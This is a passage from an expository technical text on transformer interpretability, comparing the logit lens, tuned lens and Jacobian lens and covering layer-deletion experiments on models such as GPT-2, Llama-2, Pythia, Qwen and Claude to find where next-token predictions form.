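The transformer architecture doesn't guarantee that applying W_U to an intermediate state will produce a meaningful prediction. nostalgebraist noted that one can imagine a model that computes exactly the same outputs as GPT-2, but on which the lens fails because each layer rotates the vector before doing anything else.

The four-token example from the discussion of logits shows how. The state (2, 1) gave logits of 2, 1, −2 and −1, so the first token had the highest logit. Now suppose a middle layer rotates the state by a half turn, to (−2, −1), and a later layer rotates it back. The final output is unchanged and no information is lost. But between those two layers, the lens computes logits of −2, −1, 2 and 1, which rank the third token highest and the first token lowest.

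Trained models tend not to do this, and nostalgebraist gives two reasons. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so it can easily leave the vector alone by adding zero. To produce the half turn above, it would have to add (−4, −2), a vector twice as long as the state itself. This tends to keep all layers in the same coordinates unless changing them helps.

The second reason is weight decay, a part of training that penalises the sum of the squared weights and so favours many small changes over one large one. If we treat a weight of size 1 as producing a change of size 1, making the whole change in one layer incurs a penalty of 1, while spreading it over ten layers that each contribute 0.1 incurs a penalty of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. When the vector changes gradually from first to last, the lens can read sensible predictions from the layers in between.

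In GPT-2, sharing one matrix between input and output also helps, because it puts the first and last vectors in the same token coordinates. Sharing isn't required, though, since the lens still gives usable readings from the upper layers of Qwen3-8B, which has separate input and output matrices.

Residual connections can't be the whole explanation either. A reader of the original post pointed out that *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had used essentially the same technique a few months earlier. Kao, Wu and colleagues gave complete sentences to BERT, a transformer trained to restore missing words using the words on both sides, and applied its output layer to every hidden layer with no further training. In most of the models they tried, the intermediate layers returned the input tokens with more than 80% accuracy. BERT-large was an exception,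 even though it has the same residual connections and normalisation as the smaller BERT-base, so those two features alone don't guarantee that the output layer can decode the layers below.

The BERT result is weak evidence about when predictions form, though. When no words are masked, BERT has to output the word at the current position, which is already in the input. A state that barely changed from layer to layer would do well on this test. GPT-2 has to predict the next token, so at some depth its states have to stop resembling the current token and start resembling the next one.

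### English before Chinese in Llama-2

Prompts with one obvious answer show that change more clearly. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested the three sizes of Llama-2, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. In their main task, the prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. They chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so at each layer they could read off the probability of the right Chinese word, 花, and of its English counterpart, "flower".

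In the first half of the layers, neither word had noticeable probability. The distribution was almost flat, with an entropy of about 14 bits, compared with about 15 for a uniform distribution over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook it, and rose sharply in the last five layers. In the 80-layer model, the flat phase covered layers 1 to 40, English led in layers 41 to 70, and Chinese led from layer 71 on.

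A fill-in-the-gap task gave the same pattern. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of that word rose alongside that of its English translation. For German, French and Russian words, the probability of the English translation rose first even in the repetition task.

It is tempting to conclude that the model translates into English and then into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues argue for something subtler, based on how much of each state W_U can pick up. They compare the state's direction with the rows of W_U, using the cosine (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for vectors at right angles), and define "token energy" E by

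E(h)² = average of cos²(h, w_i) over all tokens i / average of cos²(w_i, w_j) over all pairs of tokens.

The denominator scales E so that a typical token's own row would score about 100%. In the 80-layer model, E stayed near 20% until layer 70 and then climbed to about 30%. So throughout the English phase, most of the state pointed in directions that have little effect on the logits. They interpret this to mean that the middle layers represent the concept of a flower, along with context and information about the target language. The English token is the nearest of those that express this concept because almost 90% of the training text was English. The last layers then turn the concept into a word and drop the information that is no longer needed.

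That is an interpretation, and the tasks were simple. In layers 41 to 70, the lens gives a word that has the right meaning but is not the final token. Whether the prediction has "formed" by layer 50 therefore depends on whether that requires only the right meaning or also the exact token. A test that counts only the exact final token would find nothing until about layer 70.

Later work found a similar detour for spelling. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including two sizes of Llama 3.1, to rewrite Malayalam words in other scripts. When Llama-2-13B had to write the Malayalam word for "tiger", *kaduva*, in the Devanagari script, the lens showed the Latin-letter pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" in the upper half of the stack before the Devanagari characters replaced them. Llama-3.1-8B showed Latin-letter pieces in its last ten layers for all five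 target scripts. *The Latin Substrate* also cites evidence that the detour need not pass through English: the intermediate layers of Japanese models alternate between English and Japanese depending on the target language.

The choice of Llama-2 for the "tiger" example reflects a practical limit of the lens, which can only show single tokens. Llama-2's vocabulary has whole Devanagari characters, while newer tokenisers split them into bytes, and a top reading that is only part of a character tells the reader very little.

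### The depth at which the top token settles

To compare models, researchers reduce each column of the table to one number, the settling layer. This is the first layer from which the lens's top token stays the same through the final layer. In the invented readings above, "trumpet" leads at layer 20 but "piano" leads at layer 30, so the settling layer comes after layer 30.

Researchers also call this moment a saturation event, a notion that *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) traces to 2022 work by Geva and colleagues. Later layers can still change the rest of the distribution. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) found that in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the top token tends to settle first, the second-ranked token at a later layer, the third later still, and so on.

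In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) measured settling depth in six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. (This is a different Hu from the one who worked on the Belief State Transformer.) The share of tokens that settled in the top quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and was above half in five of the six models. If tokens settled evenly across the layers, the share would be about a quarter. In gpt-oss-20B, the median token settled at 87% of the depth, which is the 21st of 24 layers.

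The distribution narrowed earlier than that. Its entropy rose at first, then fell steeply around the middle layers, before the top token had settled. nostalgebraist saw a similar pattern in GPT-2, where the set of likely tokens narrowed by the middle layers and their final ranking formed later.

Hu's sample was small and somewhat unusual. The models continued nine prompts by always choosing the most likely token, and the prompts lacked the chat format that most of the models were trained on. Some models began repeating the same text. In one run of 2,048 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B used only 45 distinct tokens. The lowest figure in the study therefore comes from largely repetitive output and may not apply to ordinary text.

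*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* reports a more extreme result from a much larger sample. It tests eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 16 million tokens of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. It divides the layers into three phases, which on average cover the first 20%, the next 59% and the last 21%. The plain lens's top token matched the model's final prediction at about 1% of positions in the first phase, 3 to 10% in the second, and 30 to 50% in the third.

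Models that take speech as input differ in how early their final prediction appears. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) used a more lenient test, which a layer passed if its top three tokens included the model's final prediction. Qwen2.5-Omni's pass rate reached 40% in its middle layers and rose further from layer 21. Kimi-Audio's was zero until layer 19, then rose sharply at layer 21 and soon approached 100%.

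One hope was to save computation by stopping a model once its answer had settled. Hu's figures limit the average saving. In the five models that use all their parameters for every token, the layers above the mean settling layer hold between 7 and 24% of the parameters. Saving even that much would require a rule that perfectly predicts the settling layer, which can be identified only after the remaining layers have run.

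Some evidence suggests that late changes to the top token are more than noise. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measured the share of tokens whose lens readings were still changing in late layers while reasoning models worked on hard problems, and found that this share correlated positively with accuracy. The correlation doesn't show that the late revisions produced the right answers.

In models other than GPT-2, the next token is readable early only in a weak sense. Predictions for some easy tokens are settled in the early layers, and the candidates often narrow by the middle layers. But in most current models measured so far, the model's own readout doesn't give the final prediction until the late layers, and in the first half of Llama-2 it reveals almost nothing.

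Late readings have two possible explanations, which the plain lens can't separate. The upper layers may determine the token, or the prediction may already be present lower down in coordinates that W_U doesn't share, as in the half-turn example. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) recount in *Lenses* that the plain lens also gives poor results on some entire models, including BLOOM and OPT-125M, which makes the second explanation a serious possibility. Those failures led researchers to train a correction for each layer. Finding out which layers the output depends on requires experiments that change the states themselves.

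## Lenses that correct for differences between layers

In the half-turn example, where a middle layer has turned the state (2, 1) into (−2, −1), multiplying by −1 before applying W_U restores the right logits. In a real model, researchers don't know in advance what correction each layer needs, so they have to estimate it. For the tuned lens, they train the correction to reproduce the model's output. For the Jacobian lens, they calculate it from the model's derivatives. Both lenses can give sensible words in layers where the plain logit lens gives nonsense. The words often differ, because the tuned lens predicts the next token, while the Jacobian lens identifies words the state tends to make the model write, now or later.

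### The tuned lens

For each layer l, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, learned a matrix A_l and a vector b_l, and read the hidden state as

p_l = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l)).

The model, including W_U, stays fixed. Training starts with A_l as the identity matrix and b_l as zero, which is equivalent to the plain logit lens.

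The vector b_l supplies what the later layers add regardless of the text, which the plain lens leaves out. Suppose the final state in the four-token example is still (2, 1), but the later layers always add (0, 3), so the state before them is (2, −2). The plain lens then gives logits of 2, −2, −2 and 2, a tie between the first and fourth tokens. Setting b_l to (0, 3) gives the correct logits of 2, 1, −2 and −1.

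The matrix A_l corrects for changes of coordinates, such as the half turn. Belrose and colleagues found that how the numbers in a hidden state vary together changes gradually with depth, and often sharply at the final layer. At some depths, a few of the numbers also vary far more than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two such outliers first appear at layer 4.

Training minimises KL(p_L‖p_l), averaged over a large body of text. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens. They chose the model's output distribution as the target, rather than the actual next word, so that training would not push a lens to learn more about language than the model has learned.

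### Gains over the plain lens

On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the plain lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in a version that also ran the last transformer layer. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the plain lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. The tuned lens worked on all these models.

Belrose and colleagues also found that the plain lens is systematically biased toward some tokens. They measured this by comparing the average of the lens's distributions over all positions in a dataset with the average of the model's final distributions. Without bias, the two averages would match. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between them was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the average final distributions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, differed by only 0.0068 bits. With a bias this large, one can predict which way the lens's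 readings will move in later layers without looking at the text, so a change in a reading is poor evidence that the model has just worked something out.

The tuned lens had much lower bias than the plain lens, and it had lower perplexity for every model family tested, including models of up to 20 billion parameters. The lower bias is partly a direct result of training, since b_l can shift the average output to where it should be. The corrections also transfer, which is a stronger sign that they reflect the model. A correction trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers. Corrections trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, with a penalty of at most 0.3 bits per byte of text.

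The settling layer is more meaningful when measured with a better lens. Belrose and colleagues measured it for multiple-choice questions in Pythia 12B, then used saved copies of the model from 143 points in training to find when its answer to each question stopped changing. Answers the model learned later in training also tended to settle in later layers. This correlation was positive in all 11 tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, but was negative in two of them when measured with the plain lens.

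An earlier layer's answer is sometimes better than the final layer's. When the prompt contained worked examples with wrong answers, the tuned lens's accuracy on one task peaked at an early layer in BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, then fell to chance by the last layer. A measure of agreement with the final output would count the better early answers as failures.

### Does the model use what the tuned lens reads?

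A trained lens might match the model's output by relying on something in the state that the model ignores. To test this, Belrose and colleagues looked for the directions the lens depends on most. They erased a direction by replacing the state's component along it with that component's average over a dataset, then measured how much the lens's distribution changed. After finding the most influential direction, they repeated the search, each time considering only directions at right angles to those already found. They then erased the same directions inside the model and let the remaining layers run.

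At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions with the largest effect on the lens also tended to have the largest effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. A second test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the state's content along the ten most influential directions with content from another text. The lens's prediction and the model's output tended to shift in similar ways, especially in later layers, and the match was somewhat better than for the plain lens.

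These tests show that the lens uses parts of the state that the model also uses, but not that the model has already made the prediction the lens gives. A lens that identified only the current token and predicted the word that usually follows it would also depend on directions the model needs, because the model needs information about the current token too.

### Eight recent models and three phases

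In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni trained tuned lenses for the eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models on which the plain lens had done so badly. The difference is large:

| Phase | Average share of depth | Trained lens matches final top token | Plain lens matches final top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19.8% | about 20%, rising to 35% | about 1% |
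| Second | 59.0% | rising to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Third | 21.2% | still rising | 30–50% |

The figure for the first layer is uncertain because the paper gives about 20% in its introduction and 28 to 33% in its detailed results. Both are far above the plain lens's figure. For many tokens, then, the final prediction appears late under the plain lens because earlier layers use different coordinates from the final layer, and a simple decoder can already find the right token in the middle layers.

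Lombardo and colleagues derived the phases from the corrections themselves, not from these match rates. For each layer, they found the directions in the hidden state that the correction changes most, and measured how closely these lined up with the next layer's. The similarity rises over the lower layers, stays nearly flat through the middle and falls towards the top. They placed the two boundaries between phases where the curve bends. Each phase's share of depth varies between models, with standard deviations of 7 to 12 percentage points. In deeper models, most of the extra layers are in the middle phase, which grows by 0.89 layers for every added layer in Qwen2.5 and by 0.62 in OLMo2.

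They interpret the first phase as putting a set of candidates into the state, the second as gradually raising one candidate above the others, and the third as writing that candidate in a form W_U can decode. Some of the evidence for the third phase doesn't depend on a lens. The vectors the layers add become up to ten times larger in that phase, and in most of the models they concentrate in fewer directions.

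The boundaries are less certain than the general picture. The procedure searches for one bend in each half of the network, so it would produce three phases for any curve that rises, flattens and falls. The trained lens's match rate rises smoothly across both boundaries. Lombardo and colleagues attribute the plain lens's early failure to superposition, in which the model stores several features in overlapping directions. The gap between the two lenses doesn't establish this, because a half turn would produce the same gap without any overlap. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

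### Could the lens be making the early guesses?

A trained lens can get some predictions right without using information from the hidden state. If the state contained nothing about the text, the lens could only output one fixed distribution q. The q that minimises the average of KL(p_L‖q) is the average of the model's final distributions, which is in effect a table of word frequencies. For example, if the model gives two tokens probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) in half of all contexts and (0.4, 0.6) in the other half, the lens will learn (0.6, 0.4). Its top token will then match the model's half the time.

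A lens on the starting vector h_0 could do better, because h_0 identifies the current token. The lens could learn what the model usually predicts after each token, such as "York" after "New", which is roughly a bigram table (a list of which word tends to follow which). The state after the first layer still carries the current token, along with whatever one round of attention has added. Some of the early matches may therefore come from a table stored in the lens rather than from a prediction the model has already formed.

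Training on the model's own output doesn't rule this out. It discourages the lens from learning more than the whole model has learned, but that includes what the upper layers have learned. So a lens at layer 1 can learn a word association that the model applies only at layer 20.

Comparing the first layer's match rate with that of a lens trained on h_0, or of a plain bigram table, would settle the matter, but Lombardo and colleagues report neither comparison, so their figure for the first layer can't be taken as the share of tokens the model has already predicted by then. The increase with depth is better evidence. Every layer's lens has the same form and the same training, so a stored table can't by itself explain why the match rate climbs to 56%. The states must be getting easier to decode into the final prediction well before W_U can decode them.

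*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* describes the process as "guess-then-refine". In its account, early layers have little context to work with and favour frequent words, which later layers replace with words that fit the text. But the early readings would look much the same if the lens itself supplied the word frequencies, so lens readings are better evidence for the later refinement than for the early guess.

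Belrose and colleagues found another sign of gradual refinement. In Pythia 6.9B, they compared the vector each layer adds with the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction that would make the prediction worse. At every layer, the added vector pointed away from the gradient at least 95% of the time. The effect was small, since the cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value, but it was far larger than expected from random vectors with the same number of dimensions.

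### The Jacobian lens

A readout designed to predict the next token can miss the steps that lead to it. For example, partway through processing the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the state may represent a spider but not yet the number 8. Training pushes a tuned lens to turn "spider" into "8", because the model will output "8". Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" in this way. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead identifies the words that a state makes the model more likely to write, at that position or any later one, on average across texts.

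The calculation goes as follows.

1. Choose a layer l and a position t in some text, and add a small vector δ to the hidden state h_l(t). When the remaining layers run, the final state at t may change, and so may the final states at later positions, because attention can pass the change along.
2. For a very small δ, the change in the final state at position t′ is proportional to δ. It equals Kδ, where K = ∂h_L(t′)/∂h_l(t) is the Jacobian, a matrix with d rows and d columns. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final state per unit of change in the j-th number of h_l(t).
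3. Average these matrices over all positions t, over all t′ from t onwards, and over a thousand texts: J_l = E[∂h_L(t′)/∂h_l(t)].
4. Use the average in place of the remaining layers: lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l)).

A Jacobian computed on a single text reflects both a state's general tendency to promote a word and how the model uses that state in that particular text. Averaging Jacobians across texts is meant to keep the general tendency and remove the text-specific effects.

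The formula gives sensible results in two simple cases. In the half-turn example, K for the current position is −1 times the identity matrix, so the lens undoes the turn with no training. At the last layer, a final state affects only its own position, so K is the identity matrix when t′ = t and zero otherwise. The average J_L is then a fraction of the identity matrix. Normalisation cancels this scaling, so the J-lens gives exactly the model's output.

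The tuned lens fits its correction to the next-token distribution at one position, whereas the J-lens is not fitted to the model's predictions and has no constant term that could hold word frequencies. The plain logit lens is the J-lens with J_l set to the identity matrix. Gurnee and colleagues found that these two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and diverge in earlier layers. They still consider the plain lens useful, and more useful than the tuned lens for finding intermediate steps.

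### Counting to five

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic ran most of their experiments on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, they asked it to "Count to five and introspect deeply", and it wrote the numbers from one to five.

At the positions where the model was counting, the J-lens readings in the middle layers included "thoughts", "consciousness" and "claude". They also included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer but describe how far the count had got. In the last few layers, the token the model was about to write replaced these words. The middle layers therefore held content related to the instruction and the progress of the task, not simply an early draft of the next number.

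A more controlled example shows the same pattern. The model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation. Partway through "crookedly", the readings changed with depth from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven", the answer. In the final layers they switched to "edly", the rest of the word.

### What the J-lens shows at each depth

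To compare models, Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of depth, from 0 to 100. Up to about 38, the J-lens readings are mostly noise. From about 38 to 92, they contain abstract words related to the text or the task. The paper calls this band the workspace. Above 92, the readings become predictions of the next token.

Several measurements change at about the same depths. The readings almost never include the model's actual next token in the early layers. They include it slightly more often with each layer through the middle, then much more often in the last few. In the middle band, the top word often stays the same from one position to the next, as a topic or task would. In the early and final layers, it changes about as often as expected by chance. About 25 words are active at a time in the middle band, each with its own direction in the hidden state, called a J-lens vector.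 Together, these vectors account for at most 10% of the variance in the hidden states.

All these measurements rely on the J-lens, so finding little readable content in the early layers may be a failure of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test that doesn't use it. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and completed them with an artificial input vector, a blend of the embeddings of two country names. As they changed the proportions of the blend, the hidden state in the early layers moved smoothly from one country towards the other. From a depth of about 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The test shows that something in the model changes at that depth, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing that could be put into words.

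In arithmetic, an answer can form late because it depends on earlier steps. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the larger model Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 49. At the last position, 21 ranked first in the J-lens readings at a depth of about 71. The next result, 42, ranked first about eight layers later on the same scale, and 49 did so only in the final layers. In patching experiments, each number affected the output at the same depths where it appeared in the readings. Here, at least, 49 appeared late because the model had to compute the other two numbers first, not because of a mismatch of coordinates.

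### Swapping one word's direction for another's

To find out whether the model uses the words that appear in the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged them. Let v_s be the J-lens vector for "spider" and v_t the one for "ant". If V is the matrix with these two columns and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, then c = V⁺h gives the amount of each vector in the state h. The patched state is

h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c),

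where c_swapped has the two amounts exchanged. If the vectors were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), for instance, the state (3, 1, 5) would become (1, 3, 5). Everything at right angles to the two vectors stays as it was.

This swap changed the model's top answer from "8" to "6" in the question about the animal that spins webs. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, swapping in a random alternative of the same kind produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

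Swapping the animals, which are the middle step, took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers. If the animal swap worked by inserting the new answer directly, because the vector for "spider" contains a little of the vector for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the part of a hidden state that the J-lens can read with the part it can't. Without using the J-lens, they built a vector for each concept, such as a spider, by averaging hidden states over many prompts that imply the concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They then split each vector into a combination of up to 25 J-lens vectors, which held 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the J-lens part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping only the remainder changed it on 28%, or 6% when they prevented the remainder from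 bringing the concept back into the J-lens directions in later layers. Most of each vector's variance thus had little to do with how the model used the concept to answer these questions.

The model can use the same vector to answer different questions. Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, rising to 101 at double strength. They failed most often where the original word was weakly present in the J-lens, as with numbers.

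A word can also appear in the J-lens without affecting the output. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in languages such as Spanish, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states. The model then said French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable in all three tasks, but the model used it only in the first two.

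A broader test removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. It left the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens in place to avoid blocking the answer itself. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Accuracy on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely fell, and the next-token prediction changed much less at most positions in ordinary text. Accuracy on school maths problems fell less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. The prediction for many ordinary tokens therefore seems to depend little on the words, other than the likely next tokens, that the J-lens shows in the middle layers, but those words matter when the model has to work out an intermediate step.

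Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-lens as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it can show only concepts that have a single token of their own, and many concepts don't. They mention this as one possible reason for the poor results with numbers, because the representation the model uses to compute with a small number may not match the vector for that number's token.

### Which positions dominate the average

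J_l gives every pair of positions the same weight, but the pairs differ greatly in how strongly they affect each other. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured this with what they call Jacobian energy:

E_l(t, t′) = ‖∂h_L(t′)/∂h_l(t)‖².

The energy of a pair of positions (t, t′) is large when a small change to the hidden state at t has a large effect on the final state at t′. The total energy falls with depth. A small share of the pairs holds most of it, and this concentration increases in later layers.

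Part of the fall may be due to scale. Lombardo and colleagues found that later layers in their models add larger vectors, so a change of fixed size is probably a smaller fraction of a late state than of an early one. The energy therefore doesn't directly measure how much of a state's content matters.

The strongest pairs form two patterns. In the first, which is especially prominent in later layers, t′ equals t or comes soon after it, so the state mainly affects its own next-token prediction and perhaps the next few. In the second, a few positions affect many later ones or are affected by many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues suggest that these positions explain how the J-lens can show stable concepts despite averaging over so many pairs.

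A final state cannot affect later positions, so the architecture guarantees how the first pattern ends. The measurement also shows that influence narrows in the layers before the final one. The switch from abstract words to the next token in Claude's upper layers is what we would expect if the same narrowing happens there.

If most pairs contribute little, leaving them out should make the lens less noisy. Yan and colleagues report that using only the 10 to 20% of positions with the highest energy made the lens considerably better at finding correct intermediate concepts. They also tried to separate the two patterns by keeping or removing the pairs with t′ = t, but this didn't work as they had hoped, because the lens's abilities to predict the next token and to show concepts rose and fell together.

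### When an average Jacobian is a valid readout

A Jacobian describes the effect of a tiny change around one particular state. The J-lens averages many Jacobians and applies the average to an entire state rather than to a tiny change, so it isn't obvious that this should work.

Yan and colleagues offer a justification. Let y be the average of the final states from position t onwards. The best straight-line prediction of y from the hidden state h, in the sense of least squares, uses the matrix

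W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

Stein's lemma implies that if the hidden states follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian equals W* exactly. The J-lens would then be the best linear estimate of the model's average present and future final state. This would also weaken the contrast that Gurnee and colleagues draw between their causal method and the correlational tuned lens, because a least-squares fit depends only on correlations. The main remaining difference would be what each lens predicts.

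Hidden states are not Gaussian, though. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that hidden states are notorious for outliers, a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Outliers can make a function's average slope very different from the slope of the best straight line through the data. For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number h, which is 0 nine times out of ten and 10 otherwise, and the output is h². The slope of h² is 2h, which averages 2, but the best straight line runs from (0, 0) to (10, 100) and has a slope of 10.

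Yan and colleagues allow for such an error, and for a second one that arises because a linear approximation cannot exactly match a non-linear computation. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrink as the layer gets closer to the output. They suggest that this is why the J-lens fails in early layers, where many non-linear steps still separate the state from the output. If they are right, noisy readings in the first third of a model are weak evidence of what the states there contain.

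Ostrow and colleagues take a different approach and ask which directions survive the averaging. An average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it, and in four open language models they found that it had a visibly different profile. For a direction v of length 1, they split the strength of the lens's response into three factors:

‖J_l v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v).

The first factor, a, is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final states. The other two lie between 0 and 1. Lag coherence, ρ_τ, is high when the effect is the same at every later position, and context coherence, ρ_c, is high when it is the same in every text. For example, if a change along v always has an effect of size 1 that is constant across positions, a and ρ_τ are both 1. If that effect pushes the final state one way in three texts out of four and the opposite way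 in the fourth, the average effect is 0.5, so ρ_c is 0.5. If the texts were evenly split between the two directions, the average would be 0 and the lens would not respond to v.

The J-lens is therefore most reliable for content that has a strong and similar effect wherever it occurs. A document's topic probably qualifies, because it affects many later words in similar ways. The effect of the current word's type, such as noun or verb, varies by position and tends to average out. Content that the context can reverse also tends to average out, as when a prompt includes "today is opposite day".

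(Ostrow and colleagues average only over later positions, while Gurnee and colleagues include the current one. Their analysis should therefore fit the middle layers better than the last few, where the effect on the current position dominates.)

This selection affects how the layer profile should be interpreted. Gurnee and colleagues found that words in the middle layers persist from one position to the next, but the averaging already favours persistent content. The small share of variance also doesn't show how much the model represents, since Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens selects can account for any share of the variance, however small or large. A feature that raises a word's probability in half of all texts and lowers it in the other half could determine the next token every time without appearing in the J-lens.

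## Removing and altering layers to find where predictions form

A lens may show "trumpet" at layer 20 even though the layers above don't use it, just as Claude didn't use the readable word "Spanish" when it continued a Spanish passage. The upper layers could compute the answer from something else in the state, such as the fact that the text is about a jazz musician. Researchers test whether the upper layers use "trumpet" by changing the computation.

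Deleting a layer means that it adds nothing to the residual stream, so h_l equals h_(l−1). Swapping two neighbouring layers keeps both but changes the input to each. Skipping a layer only at early positions shows whether processing at later positions depends on the layer's output there. Patching leaves every layer in place and replaces a hidden state.

If deleting a layer ruins the output, the output depends on that layer, but the layer may only have prepared the input for later layers. A layer may also have contributed to the prediction even if deleting it changes little. In the four-token example, the first token's logit is the state's first number and the second token's logit is its second number. Suppose the state is (0, 1) and two layers then add (2, 0) each. The final state is (4, 1), so the model predicts the first token. Deleting either layer leaves (2, 1), and the model still predicts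 the first token. Deleting both leaves (0, 1), and the model predicts the second token. Testing one layer at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters, although together they produced the prediction.

### Deleting and swapping

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted and swapped layers in four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top predictions.

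Within that range, the effect varied greatly by layer. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model and left the predictions spread thinly over the vocabulary. Deleting a middle layer did far less damage, and swapping two middle layers did even less, so their order seems to matter little. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in some models, though GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. Belrose and colleagues had also found that only the first layer was crucial, since deleting any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly.

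Removing the first layer has a large effect, but this is little evidence of where predictions form. Lad and colleagues treat that layer as an extension of the embedding, without which the rest of the network has no usable information about the current token. The middle-layer results are more informative because they show that no single middle layer in these models is necessary for most predictions.

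### Feed-forward updates that promote tokens

One reason for this robustness may be that many small updates push towards the same token. A feed-forward part adds a fixed vector v_i for each of its neurons, in an amount m_i that depends on the text:

f_l = m_1v_1 + m_2v_2 + … (plus a constant in some models).

If we ignore normalisation, neuron i therefore changes the logit of token w by m_i (w · v_i), where w is the token's row of W_U. If the state in the four-token example is (2, 1) and a neuron adds twice the vector (0, 1), the state becomes (2, 3) and the second token's logit rises above the first's.

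Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, found that these vectors often promote tokens that express a recognisable concept. They used this finding to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half. The tokens a vector promotes therefore reflect its effect on the model's output, and are not just a by-product of reading it through W_U.

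In 16 models from five families, Lad and colleagues counted the neurons that strongly raise the logits of a few tokens (prediction neurons) and those that strongly lower the logits of a few (suppression neurons). Prediction neurons start to appear around the middle of the network and are most common at about 85% of its depth. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the final layers.

Lad and colleagues tested whether such neurons work as a group by training probes on 32 of them in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model. Probes combining several prediction neurons did better than any single neuron.

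### Four proposed stages

From these results, Lad and colleagues propose four stages of inference. In the first, detokenization, early layers join the pieces of words and names. Attention in these layers concentrates on nearby tokens, and one head in Pythia 2.8B moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece. In the second, feature engineering, the model builds features that represent meaning, while the logit lens still shows an almost flat distribution. In the third, prediction ensembling, which begins at about the midpoint, the model turns those features into likely next tokens. In the fourth, residual sharpening, the last layers suppress unlikely tokens and adjust the model's confidence.

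To test the idea that the last layers mostly sharpen a prediction that already exists, researchers ran a block of five layers with each layer repeated once. Repeating layers in the upper half made the final distribution narrower, and repeating those at 80 to 90% of the depth also improved scores on some benchmarks. These results fit the idea.

The middle boundary has weaker support. It rests on neurons classified by their weights and on the plain logit lens, which can miss predictions held in other coordinates. The deletion results clearly separate only the two ends of the network from the layers between them. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries approximate and say that several stages may share a layer and that tokens may follow different paths.

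### How far the upper half affects later tokens

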